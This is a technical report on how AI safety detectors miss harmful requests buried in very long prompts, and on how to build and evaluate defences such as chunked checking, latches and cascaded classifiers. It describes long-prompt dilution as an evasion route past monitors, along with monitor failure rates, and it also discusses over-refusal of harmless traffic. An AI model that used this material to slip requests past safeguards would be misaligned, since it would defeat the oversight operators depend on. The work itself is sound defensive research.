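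Difficulty finding the relevant entry probably explains some of these refusals. For one text format at 512,000 tokens, three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers to ordinary factual questions were statements that it didn't have enough information. But Haiku answered 82% to 87% of ordinary questions correctly at 128,000 tokens in three of the four formats, so this difficulty can't be the whole reason it declined so many questions with false premises.

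Long contexts therefore don't always weaken refusal. These results don't show that long inputs make models better at refusing harmful requests, because declining to confirm a number is a different behaviour. They do suggest that GPT-4.1-nano's refusals may have risen in the agent study because the model was failing to follow the task. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals they counted. Besides length, examples earlier in a prompt can change how readily a model complies.

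### Which failures each explanation covers

Dilution best explains why guard models that give one label at the end miss a short harmful passage in unrelated text. Dilution alone doesn't explain why they do worse when the passage is in the middle than when it is at the start. The scoring-rule explanation covers probes that score the passage correctly but lose the alarm when they average the scores. It doesn't apply to a model's own refusal, or to harm that no token score reveals. Recognition without action covers models that identify the harm and still comply, as GPT-oss-20b did in the cases where it gave a warning first. None of the three covers refusals caused by a loss of task ability, or the many failures on inferred harm in which the model never recognised the aim as harmful.

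No one has yet followed the same long prompts from the early token scores to the answer. Kramár and colleagues tested probes without looking at the answers, and Chen and colleagues tested guards without a protected model. The agent and inference studies measured answers without reading activations. With one open model, researchers could record the scores on the request and the harm and refusal signals at the start of the reply, then apply each repair separately to the prompts that the model answered. Until then, we can't say how often a model that answers the payroll request has lost the evidence of harm by the end of the code, and how often it still has that evidence and answers anyway.

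## Whether an early alarm should be kept or judged again

If a probe raises an alarm on the payroll request and then reads 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the system needs a rule for how the code affects the alarm. A latch keeps the alarm in force to the end, whatever the code contains. The alternative is a fresh judgement, in which a detector reads the request, the code and perhaps the answer, and its verdict replaces the alarm.

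Keeping an early alarm does harm when the alarm is false. A security manual that quotes a harmful request could set off the probe, and the alarm would then stay on whatever the next 300 pages contained. Judging the prompt again can take those pages into account, but guard models miss harmful passages in long text like this.

The choice also depends on who controls the later text. In an attack, the person who wrote the request also chose what follows it, and can add a claim that the work is authorised, which a detector cannot check. Any rule that lets later text clear an alarm therefore gives the attacker some influence over the verdict. This is a good reason to keep the alarm when one anonymous user wrote the whole prompt, but a weaker one when the harmful passage is in a document that the user only wants summarised.

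### What a latch costs

Latches are most natural in classifiers that check an answer while the model writes it. *SentGuard* points out that a later unsafe verdict can't withdraw text the user has already received. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier Anthropic study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output classifier that scores the answer at every token. By the end of training, its prediction is the highest score so far in the answer, because a system that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back.

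Inputs differ from outputs because the model hasn't started to answer while the system reads the prompt. A short delay exposes nobody to harmful text, so the system has time to judge the alarm again. The reason to keep an input alarm is that later processing might lose it.

Acting on the first alarm can block harmless text. *FreoStream* gives the example of a classifier that blocks a text about preventing overdoses when it reaches the word "overdose". *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reads an answer one sentence at a time and stops it at the first score above a threshold. The guard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically after 7% of the text, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. But it needed a low threshold to do this, and it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

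Of the unsafe answers that the guard in *PGuard* (2026) detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. That figure leaves out the unsafe answers the guard missed, and it doesn't measure how often harmless answers set off an equally early alarm. How useful it is to keep an early alarm depends on how often harmful answers set one off compared with harmless ones.

Better training can greatly improve that ratio. Sharma and colleagues' first system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then gave the classifiers many more examples of permitted content, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. With rules covering the same weapons topics, the refusal rate fell to about 1.74%. The new system still stopped an answer at the first score above the threshold, so the latch wasn't responsible for most of the original refusals.

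Ordinary chat traffic is mostly short, though. On very long harmless prompts, the Gemini probes that kept the highest score had false-positive rates ranging from under 1% to 82%, depending on their design and threshold.

### Checking segments separately

Checking a long input in segments also works as a latch, because one segment flagged as harmful keeps the whole input flagged, however many other segments are harmless. The main drawback is that every segment is another chance of a false alarm.

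The earlier formula for false alarms on single tokens applies to segments too. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it raises a false alarm on 6.2% of harmless inputs with 64 segments and 39% of those with 500. To lower the rate to 0.1% of inputs with 500 segments, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless segment in 500,000.

Real errors are correlated. A guard that wrongly flags one page of a security manual will probably flag other pages of it too. If the errors overlapped completely, so that the guard flagged either every segment of an input or none, the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm would stay at 0.1% however many segments there were. If no input ever had more than one error, the share would reach 6.4% for 64 segments and 50% for 500. Correlation therefore usually lowers this share, but it concentrates the alarms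 on the same people. If a security engineer pastes in similar manuals every day, the system may block nearly all of them.

Chen and colleagues measured how false alarms grew in practice. The table gives the average false-positive rate of six guards, in percent, for the shortest and longest segments tested.

| Input length in words | Number of 64-word segments | False-positive rate | Number of 512-word segments | False-positive rate |
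|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 21.8 | 1 | 14.2 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 30.8 | 2 | 16.6 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 44.3 | 8 | 22.2 |
| 16,384 | 256 | 64.2 | 32 | 29.7 |
| 32,768 | 512 | 75.5 | 64 | 34.9 |

The rates start high because every harmless input contains a passage from a safety benchmark, and some of those benchmarks collect harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rates should be lower on ordinary traffic. They rise down each column mostly because of the encyclopedia text around the passage, even though the team had already removed extracts that guard models flagged.

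This growth is slower than independent errors would produce. Between 4 and 16 segments, each added segment sets off an alarm in about 1% of the inputs that had none, but between 256 and 512 segments, it does so in only about 0.15%. At the earlier pace, more than 99% of inputs would have an alarm by 512 segments. Overlapping errors would explain the slowdown, but so would differences between the six guards, because those that raise the most false alarms soon have few unflagged inputs left.

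A short segment is also more likely to cause a false alarm than a long one. With 64 segments, the false alarm rate was 44.3% for 64-word segments and 34.9% for 512-word segments. A 64-word segment may begin in the middle of a sentence and lack the context that shows it is harmless.

The opposite problem is harm that no single segment contains. If a boundary splits a harmful passage, each half may look harmless. Overlapping segments would fix that, but they don't help when the relevant pieces are tens of thousands of words apart. In the study by Fu and colleagues described above, 46.3% of the requests that required inference had no piece with any sign of harm. A guard that checks pieces one at a time can't detect those requests, so only a judgement of the whole text, or of the answer, can work.

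### What chunking and sharpening gained

Chen and colleagues call the segment method chunked detection. Their second remedy, attention-head sharpening, leaves the input whole and lowers the softmax temperature in a few of the attention heads that favour the harmful passage. It can be applied without knowing where the passage is.

Sharpening should have a large effect, going by the earlier example of 100 harmful tokens with a score advantage of 3 among 32,000. The passage receives a share of 0.059. Halving the temperature doubles every difference between scores, so the advantage becomes 6. Since exp(6) is about 403, the share becomes

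100 × 403 / (100 × 403 + 31,900) ≈ 0.56

The same setting gives only 0.039 at a million tokens, so a fixed temperature postpones dilution without preventing it.

The real gains were smaller. At 32,768 words, the six guards' average F1 score for unsafe inputs was 40.2 without a remedy. The best sharpening setting, which halved the temperature in 10% of the heads, raised it to 56.2, while chunking into 256-word segments raised it to 78.1. Sharpening more strongly, by cutting the temperature to a tenth in the same heads, raised it only to 48.6 and lowered the score at 256 words from 82.7 to 79.0.

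The best settings varied with input length, so the team added routing. The guard first reads the whole input as usual, and an "unsafe" verdict stands. Otherwise, the software looks up the setting that worked best on development data for inputs of that length, with separate entries for prompts and answers, and runs the guard again with it. For some lengths, the best entry is to do nothing.

The table shows F1 scores on the main benchmark, with routing, and the average gain in points across five tests. The five tests are the main benchmark, two sets of long attacks and two sets of long model answers.

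| Guard model | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening | Average gain, chunking | Average gain, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 50.0 | 77.4 | 63.5 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 48.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 53.8 | 82.8 | 75.6 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.3 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
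| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.0 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Average | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

Guards that already handled long inputs well gained almost nothing. For the others, the five-test averages overstate the benefit of both remedies, because they include two sets of attacks with no harmless inputs, on which a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. YuFeng-XGuard's gain from chunking comes mostly from one of these sets, where 88.1% of its outputs on the full inputs contained no readable label. Chunking therefore mainly helped it answer in the right format.

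When the filler was code, the case closest to the payroll example, chunking raised the average F1 score from 67.9 to 80.0, and sharpening raised it to 76.5.

On the main benchmark, sharpening raised the false-positive rate from 16.9% to 21.9%, while chunking raised it to 29.4%. On the two sets of long answers, sharpening appeared to reduce false positives by 6 and 9 points. Routing never reverses an "unsafe" verdict, so this reduction must come from harmless inputs for which the first reading gave no readable label, which the study scores as errors. Correcting such errors on the main benchmark could hide some of the new false alarms there, so the true increase may be larger than the measured one.

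F1 scores are a poor guide to whether an operator could use these settings. More than half of the benchmark is harmful, so a false alarm lowers the score little compared with a missed attack. At 32,768 words, segments of 64 and 512 words had similar F1 scores of 76.1 and 77.5, but their false-positive rates were 75.5% and 34.9%. If traffic were almost entirely harmless, the difference in false-positive rates would determine the choice between them.

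Chunking with routing processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single reading for inputs of 256 words and 2.94 times as many for inputs of 32,768 words. Sharpening processed 1.48 to 1.76 times as many. Sharpening needs access to the guard's attention layers, so it works only with open models, while anyone who can call a guard can use chunking.

Most of the benefit came from chunking. With one fixed setting, it raised the average score over the five tests from 61.8 to 82.2, and full routing raised it to 83.6. The rule of keeping an "unsafe" verdict from the first reading added 0.1 to 0.3 points. On these tests, the guards rarely caught something in the whole input that they then missed in the segments. However, the harmful inputs were built around a passage that is harmful by itself, so the rule had little chance to help.

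### Judging the prompt and the answer together

An exchange classifier judges the model's output together with the input that produced it. The version Cunningham and colleagues describe first assesses the prompt alone, then assesses each new batch of tokens along with the prompt as the model writes. The system stores the computation for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for every batch.

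The team adopted this design because a separate input classifier could miss a request whose parts were scattered through harmless text, and a separate output classifier could miss an answer that made sense only alongside the prompt. The exchange classifier checks the prompt and answer together. Scattered requests also tend to become visible once the model starts to answer, because the answer often combines their parts. People Anthropic paid to attack the system found serious weaknesses about half as often per query as in the older design, though the new one needed 50% more computation.

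For the payroll prompt, the answer offers a second chance to catch the harm. Once the model explains how to break into the server, there is new harmful text right next to the point where the classifier decides, so the classifier no longer depends only on a request 900,000 tokens back. The answer can also show that the model is only summarizing a quoted threat, so the classifier can let through some harmless cases that an input latch would block.

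This advantage on long prompts is an inference from the design, since Cunningham and colleagues don't report how detection changes with input length. Chen and colleagues tested long model answers with the filler inside the answer, so their results don't cover a short harmful answer to a very long prompt. The classifier still has to process the codebase, and filler there could affect how it classifies the answer.

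### Cascades in use

Cascades avoid the expense of running a large classifier on everything. The two best-documented examples treat an early alarm differently.

In Anthropic's system, a probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

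Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier gives −2, the result is +1.3 and the refusal stands. If the classifier gives −6, the result is −0.5 and the exchange goes through. The early alarm counts towards the final score, but a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh it. The rule is stricter after a refusal, because one flag blocks all the text that would have followed.

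The live-traffic figures given earlier come from a trial of this system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and flagged 0.05% for refusal. If it had treated every probe alarm as a final refusal, it would have refused the whole 5.5%.

That comparison is a little unfair to latches, since a team that planned to refuse on the first alarm would set a higher threshold. The second stage allows a low threshold because a false alarm then leads to some extra computation instead of a refused customer, so the first detector can flag anything remotely suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system needs about 3.5% of the computation of their older pair of classifiers, which refused 0.073% of traffic.

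The refusal rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, and the study doesn't break the figures down by length. A system could have a 0.05% refusal rate while missing nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt.

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds for the probe's score. It treats an input as safe if the score is below the lower threshold and as unsafe if the score is above the upper one. Only inputs that score in between go to a language model, whose verdict is final, so a strong alarm stands without review.

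Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A setting that cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case also did better than Flash. Beyond the best setting, sending more cases to Flash raised the error. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the test sets weight false alarms heavily. They say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but they give no escalation or refusal rates from real traffic.

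Escalating only the doubtful cases makes sense when a detector's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* made errors on 17.2% of all cases. When it escalated the half it was least sure about, its error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%, which implies that it would have been wrong on about 29% of the escalated cases. The second detector therefore gets the hardest cases, and its average accuracy will overstate how well it does on them.

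Both designs can fail on the payroll prompt. If the probe averages its scores over the whole input, it may never escalate the case. If it does escalate, the second detector has to read the long input and may miss the request. Suppose a probe catches 97% of long attacks, as the selected Gemini probe did, and passes those it catches to guards like the six that Chen and colleagues studied, which caught 47.8% of harmful inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words. If the system acts only when both stages flag the input, and their misses are independent, it catches about 46% of the attacks, because the second stage discards more than half of the probe's correct alarms. These numbers come from different tests, so the calculation is only an illustration.

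### A closer look at the flagged passage

A compromise is to keep the alarm and use it to choose what the second detector reads. A token-level probe shows where the alarm occurred as well as how strong it was. The system could extract that passage with a few paragraphs around it and give the second detector only this short text, where dilution has little effect.

*FreoStream* comes closest to testing whether an early alarm should be kept or judged again, though on model outputs of ordinary length. A small streaming guard scores each token of the answer. When it raises an alarm, a second check predicts how the text is likely to continue and reasons about the whole to reach its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. On four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the second check reduced the average rate of unnecessary refusals from 28.7%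 to 7.2%.

The second check let few additional attacks through. Because it can cancel alarms but never add them, it could not lower the attack success rate, which rose on average from 12.0% to 12.5%. Three of the four kinds of attack succeeded exactly as often as before, and the success rate of the fourth rose from 25.5% to 27.4%. A second check can evidently clear most false alarms while keeping nearly all the correct ones, at least when the text is short enough for the checker to process properly.

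For long inputs, the support is indirect because none of these studies has tested a probe that hands a flagged passage from a long prompt to a guard. When Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful passage, the six guards' unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. With the 97% probe from the illustration above, the combined rate would rise from about 46% to 68%. The 68% is an inference and probably optimistic, because the researchers knew exactly where the passage was, while a real system would depend on the probe to find it.

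Even at 68%, the second check would discard nearly a third of the correct alarms. A weighted score like Anthropic's would lose fewer, because a high probe score could outweigh a low guard score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. It therefore makes sense to pair a probe that reads activations with a guard that reads text.

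Checking only flagged passages should also cause fewer false alarms than checking every segment. Suppose the probe flags one passage in 5% of harmless long inputs, and the guard wrongly confirms 10% of those passages. The overall false alarm rate is then 0.5%. This example uses 10% rather than the earlier 0.1% because a passage that misleads the probe is also more likely than average to mislead the guard. The 5% has to be measured on full-length inputs, since longer inputs contain more passages that could set off the probe.

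The hardest design question is how much context to give the guard. A request to translate a threatening letter for the police is harmless, even though the letter itself is harmful text. The guard therefore needs the user's instruction as well as the passage, even if they are far apart in the prompt. Later text that claims permission is less useful, for the reason given at the start of this section. A cautious system could ignore such claims and check whether the answer would give the user dangerous help.

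That suggests keeping the alarm until there is an answer to judge. If the guard clears the passage, the system could hold the model's reply in a buffer and apply a lower threshold for blocking it. The payroll answer would face a stricter check than an answer to the code alone, while a summary of the security manual could still pass. This combination is also untested, and it would delay some harmless answers.

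The buffer matters because a correct verdict doesn't help if the text has already gone out. In *FreoStream*, the model keeps writing while the second check runs, so an application that displays each word immediately could show harmful text before the verdict arrives. A software error in Sharma and colleagues' first system let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. As a result, one participant's report at first appeared to show that the safeguards had failed completely, although the classifier had raised the alarm each time.

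## How to design an evaluation of long-prompt evasion

To find out whether its system loses early alarms, a team has to test the whole path, from the first token score to the text the user receives. Testing the probe or guard model alone isn't enough, because a later stage may discard a correct alarm or act on it too late. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) makes a similar case about red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It puts system safety ahead of model robustness, and favours clear product requirements and realistic threats.

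*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends a general process. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Outside parties should gather some of that evidence or review it.

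*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on data, graders and logs. The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The guide explicitly excludes safeguard testing, but much of its advice still applies. There is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI.

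### The claim to test

The claim is that the detector raised an early alarm on the harmful passage and the user still received a harmful answer. The team should define "early alarm" and "harmful answer" before it runs anything. An early alarm could be a score above the deployed threshold on any token of the request or of the first line after it, since a detector may react only once the request is complete. A harmful answer could be text that the user received and that reached a stated grade for harm.

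Suppose the team runs 200 long prompts. The detector raises an early alarm on 150 of them, and in 45 of those cases the user still gets a harmful answer. The user gets a harmful answer in 20 of the 50 cases with no early alarm. The end-to-end harm rate is 65 in 200, or 32.5%, but only the 45 cases with an early alarm support the claim. Keeping early alarms in force wouldn't have helped in the other 20, because the detector missed the request.

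The team also has to show that the long prompt made a difference. Models give different answers on different runs, so if the team keeps only the requests that the system refuses when they arrive alone, then adds filler to those, chance variation can look like evasion. Suppose the system answers every request 10% of the time, with or without filler. A single screening run removes the requests it happened to answer that time, but when the team tests the rest in long prompts, the system answers about 10% of them. A team that screens requests should therefore run the short version again afterwards and compare the long-prompt results only with that second run.

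### Matched conditions

Each harmful request should appear in several inputs that differ in as few ways as possible. All conditions with filler should use the same filler text, so that an unusual file in a codebase can't affect only some of them.

| Condition | Input | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | The harmful request without filler | The system fails on this request at any length |
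| Early in filler | The request, then the filler | None: this is the case under test |
| Late in filler | The filler, then the request | The amount of filler causes the failure wherever the request is |
| Constant evidence share | A harmful passage that grows in proportion to the input | The falling evidence share causes the whole loss |
| Harmless counterpart | A permitted request on the same subject, in the same filler | The system reacts to the subject and not to the harm |
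| Filler alone | The filler with a neutral instruction | The filler itself sets off the alarm |
| Harmless task | An ordinary task of similar difficulty, in the same filler | The model can no longer do any task at this length |

For the payroll example, the harmless counterpart could ask how to secure the server against a break-in. It should match the harmful request in length, vocabulary and position, and a security expert should confirm that it is harmless. A system that refuses both requests is probably reacting to the subject. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues included harmless security requests in short prompts and conversations, but built their long harmless prompts from ordinary coding questions. Their false-positive rates for long prompts therefore don't cover a security engineer who pastes in a codebase and asks a legitimate question about it.

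The evidence share, meaning the fraction of the input that is harmful, is the hardest thing to hold constant. LongGuard's control filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage, which also put a copy next to the point where the guard gives its label. A team can avoid that by keeping all the harmful text together at the start. Suppose it tests one input with 100 harmful tokens out of 10,000, a second with 100 out of 100,000, and a third with 1,000 out of 100,000. The first and third have the same share (1%) but different lengths, and the second is as long as the third but has a share of only 0.1%. If the system catches the first and third but misses the second, the share matters more than the length.

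In this control, as in LongGuard's, more harmful text gives the detector more chances to react, so a rule that takes the maximum could improve for that reason alone. The longer passage should restate the same request without adding detail, because new detail could make the request more harmful or easier to recognise.

Testing the filler alone helps show what sets off the alarm, which the Gemini results left uncertain. If the code sets it off without the harmful request, the team can't conclude that the detector found the harm. Someone has to screen the filler for harmful content first, but not with the detector under test, because removing every file it flags would make the measured false-positive rate too low.

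The harmless task shows whether a refusal or a useless answer reflects safety or a general loss of ability. Hadeliya and colleagues found that the agents they tested got worse at both harmless and harmful tasks as the padding grew. The team could ask the model to explain how one function in the codebase calculates overtime, provided the model answers that question about as well as the harmful one when the prompts are short.

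Developers who have a version of the model without safety training can run a more direct check by giving it the same long prompt. If that version can't give a harmful answer either, the safety-trained model's safe result may only mean that it lost track of the request.

The team should repeat all this with several kinds of filler, because their effects differ. It should also include some real long documents. A request followed by a lot of unrelated text looks artificial, and the International Network warns that models may behave differently when the input suggests a test.

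### What to record

A log that contains only "safe" or "unsafe" can't show where an alarm disappeared. For every run, the team should record:

- **Token scores:** the detector's score at each token, with the positions where the harmful passage begins and ends.
- **Running maximum:** the highest score so far at each token, which shows when the alarm first crossed the threshold.
- **Final verdict:** the score after aggregation, the threshold, and the output of any second detector.
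- **Time of action:** when the system refused or stopped, and how many tokens of the answer the user had received by then.
- **Full output:** everything the model wrote, what part of it the user received, and the harm grade of that part.

At four bytes each, the token scores for a 900,000-token prompt take up 3.6 megabytes, and they are enough to test any aggregation rule that uses only those scores. Activations from a single layer take up 7.2 gigabytes for the same prompt if the layer has 4,000 numbers per token at two bytes each. To save space, a team that wants to look for harm and refusal signals inside the model can store activations only for the request and the last few tokens before the reply.

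A guard model that labels the whole input doesn't score each token, but the team can approximate token scores by running it on the request alone, then with 1,000 tokens of filler, then with 10,000, and so on. At each length, the team should record the guard's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A gradual fall suggests that evidence is fading, while a sudden drop may point to a limit on input length or some other technical fault.

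The software around a model can also shorten or alter the input. If it silently drops the oldest text when a prompt is too long, an early request never reaches the model, and safeguards don't explain the harmless result. The team should compare the number of tokens sent with the number the model received. The International Network notes that companies hosting the same model may offer different context lengths, and it recommends recording the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all settings. GovAI's report recommends separate results for each major way a developer offers a model, since the safeguards may differ between them.

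### Setting thresholds on separate data

If a team picks the threshold that gives the best results on its test prompts, those results will overstate how well the alarm works in use. The International Network recommends three sets with no items in common: a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. Those shares are rules of thumb for tests of ability, and a team measuring rare false alarms may need to keep most of its harmless prompts for the final set.

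The team has to split the data by request before it adds filler to make long prompts. Otherwise the same request can appear in training as a short prompt and in the test with a codebase attached. Kramár and colleagues describe removing this overlap from their long attacks. The team also has to keep the filler in training and test separate, because a detector tuned on one codebase may do unusually well on other prompts that contain it.

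For setting thresholds, they also used short harmless prompts that had nothing to do with coding, while the short harmless prompts in the test were all about coding. This is a stricter test than a random split, because real traffic will also differ from the prompts the team used for tuning.

The choice of what to optimise can leak information too. The Gemini team began with the stricter of its two weightings, switched to the looser one after finding that the probes missed far too many attacks, and disclosed the change. A team can limit such changes by preregistering its evaluation, or writing down the thresholds, lengths and main comparison before collecting results.

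A detector's false-positive rate can be much higher on long prompts than on short ones. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts in the Gemini test but only 1.12% of ordinary short ones at the same threshold. The team should therefore measure false positives at every length it tests, and report recall in two ways. Recall at the deployed threshold shows what share of harmful inputs the current system catches. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, with the threshold reset for each length, shows how well the detector can still tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. If only the first falls as prompts get longer, the detector needs a different threshold but may not need retraining.

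Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. To aim for 0.1% with 3,000 harmless prompts, the team would put the threshold at the third-highest score. That score depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the sample, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.24%. With 10,000 prompts and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the range narrows to about 0.05% to 0.17%.

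A team testing a probe on a left-to-right model can get the probe's results for many prompt lengths from one long run. Later text doesn't change earlier scores, so the running maximum or average at token 10,000 of a 900,000-token prompt is the same as if the prompt had ended there, as long as the model encodes positions the same way at both lengths. The team still has to generate a separate answer at each length, but it can reuse the stored computation for the text the prompts share.

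### How many cases

For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 cases and a rate of 50%, the margin of error is 0.069, or about ±7 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The margin depends on how many cases the claim applies to. In the earlier example, 45 of 150 early alarms failed to prevent a harmful answer, a rate of 30%. The margin is ±7 points, calculated from those 150 cases rather than all 200 the team ran.

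This formula fails when nothing happens. If a detector raises no false alarms on 200 harmless prompts, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that false alarms are impossible. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a result of zero became surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of no alarms in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

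p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 harmless prompts trigger no alarms, the team can say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. With 200 prompts, it can only say that the rate is below 1.5%. Kramár and colleagues tested 33,132 short harmless prompts but only 812 long ones. Their attention-pooling probe flagged none of the long prompts, so its actual false-alarm rate on such prompts could be as high as 0.37%.

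Three thousand prompts of 900,000 tokens each total 2.7 billion tokens, so a team will be strongly tempted to reuse filler. Reuse makes the prompts less independent. Suppose the team writes 30 harmless questions for each of 100 codebases. If false alarms depend entirely on the code, the team has only 100 independent cases, and zero alarms show only that the false-alarm rate is below 3%.

The overlap will usually be partial. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts per codebase and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the 3,000 prompts give as much information as about 770 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.4%. A team that can't run more long prompts should use more codebases and write fewer questions for each.

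Running the same prompt several times is worthwhile because a model's output can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. But five runs on each of 200 requests are not 1,000 independent cases. The team should average the runs for each request, then calculate the margin of error from the 200 averages.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards body NIST, warns that common benchmark analyses can conflate different notions of performance and misstate uncertainty. In this test, the likely confusion is between the system's performance on these 200 requests and its performance on other requests of the same kind. Repeated runs make the estimate for these 200 more precise, but only adding new requests can make the estimate for other requests much more precise.

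### Comparing the same request across conditions

Because every request appears both alone and in filler, the team can compare each one with itself. Some requests are easy to catch and others are hard, and a paired comparison removes most of that variation. Suppose 200 requests give these counts:

| | Harmful answer with filler | No harmful answer with filler |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answer alone** | 18 | 2 |
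| **No harmful answer alone** | 14 | 166 |

The harm rate rises from 10% for the requests alone to 16% with filler. Because 184 requests had the same result in both conditions, the direction of the effect depends on the other 16. Of these, 14 got a harmful answer only with filler and two only without it. If filler made no difference, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

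If b requests fail only with filler and c fail only alone, the difference is (b − c)/n and its 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here that gives 6 ± 3.8 points. If the team had used a different set of 200 requests for each condition, the same rates would give 6 ± 6.6 points, and the team couldn't rule out that filler has no effect.

The International Network recommends choosing the number of test items by power analysis, which estimates how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size. If about 8% of requests get different results in the two conditions, as in the example, a test needs about 170 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point rise, and about 700 for a 3-point rise.

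These calculations assume a single comparison. Seven conditions at five lengths allow dozens of comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance when there is no real effect. The team should choose one main comparison in advance, such as the request alone versus the request placed early in the longest filler, and treat the others as clues to follow up.

### Checking the grader

Hundreds of answers in each condition are too many for experts to read closely, so most teams will use a language model to grade them. The grader should see the original request and the answer, without the filler. If it had to read the whole prompt, it could miss the harm for the same reasons the guard models do. It also shouldn't know which condition an answer came from.

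Small grading errors matter a great deal when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones as harmful. If 2% of the answers are really harmful, it will report

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

The reported rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of those cases are the grader's mistakes. Experts should therefore read every answer that the grader marks as harmful, or a large random sample if there are too many. They should also read a random sample of the answers it marks as harmless. If they find no harmful answers among 150 of these, then probably fewer than 2% of the answers marked harmless are actually harmful.

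The sample has to include answers from every condition and length. If the grader errs at the same rate across all of them, its errors mostly shrink the measured difference between conditions. But long prompts may produce rambling or incomplete answers that the grader judges less accurately, and that drop in accuracy could look like a change in the system's safety.

Missing answers need their own category. Long prompts often cause timeouts and crashes, and counting these as either harmful or safe mixes server reliability into the measurement of the safeguards. When Kramár and colleagues searched for short attacks, they at first scored a missing response as a success for the attacker, and their search program then produced extremely long prompts that crashed the server.

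The corrected test counted an attack as successful only if the monitor missed it and the model's answer was harmful. To judge harm, the grader compared the answer with one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This avoids counting rewritten requests that get past the monitor because they have become harmless. A long-prompt test can likewise require the answer to the full prompt to give at least as much dangerous help as an unprotected model gives to the request alone.

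### Reporting adaptive tests

The matched conditions use fixed prompts, but real attackers can adjust their prompts after seeing how a system responds. The team therefore also needs an adaptive test, in which skilled testers try to get harmful answers by any method they can. The results depend heavily on who the testers are and how long they try.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a report on safeguards describe the assumed attacker, the active safeguards, the testers' strategy and tools, and the budget or effort. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders evaluate its models, but these details would make a weak test easier to recognise. It also says that the effort should match the assumed attacker. Too little effort supports only a claim about simple attacks, while too much can exaggerate the danger from that attacker.

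A team can report three things without revealing how any attack works. The first is what access the testers had, including how many accounts they had and whether they saw only the model's answers or also detector scores, thresholds or a description of the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, recommends giving testers at least as much access and help as the expected attackers would have. Whether testers could see the token scores matters especially in a test of early alarms, because an outside attacker normally can't see them.

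Effort includes the testers' hours, the number of attempts and the number of tokens. In the example safety case, each tester's result is a curve of the number of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent. The curve is more useful than a single success rate because it distinguishes a system that fails in ten minutes from one that fails after 50 hours.

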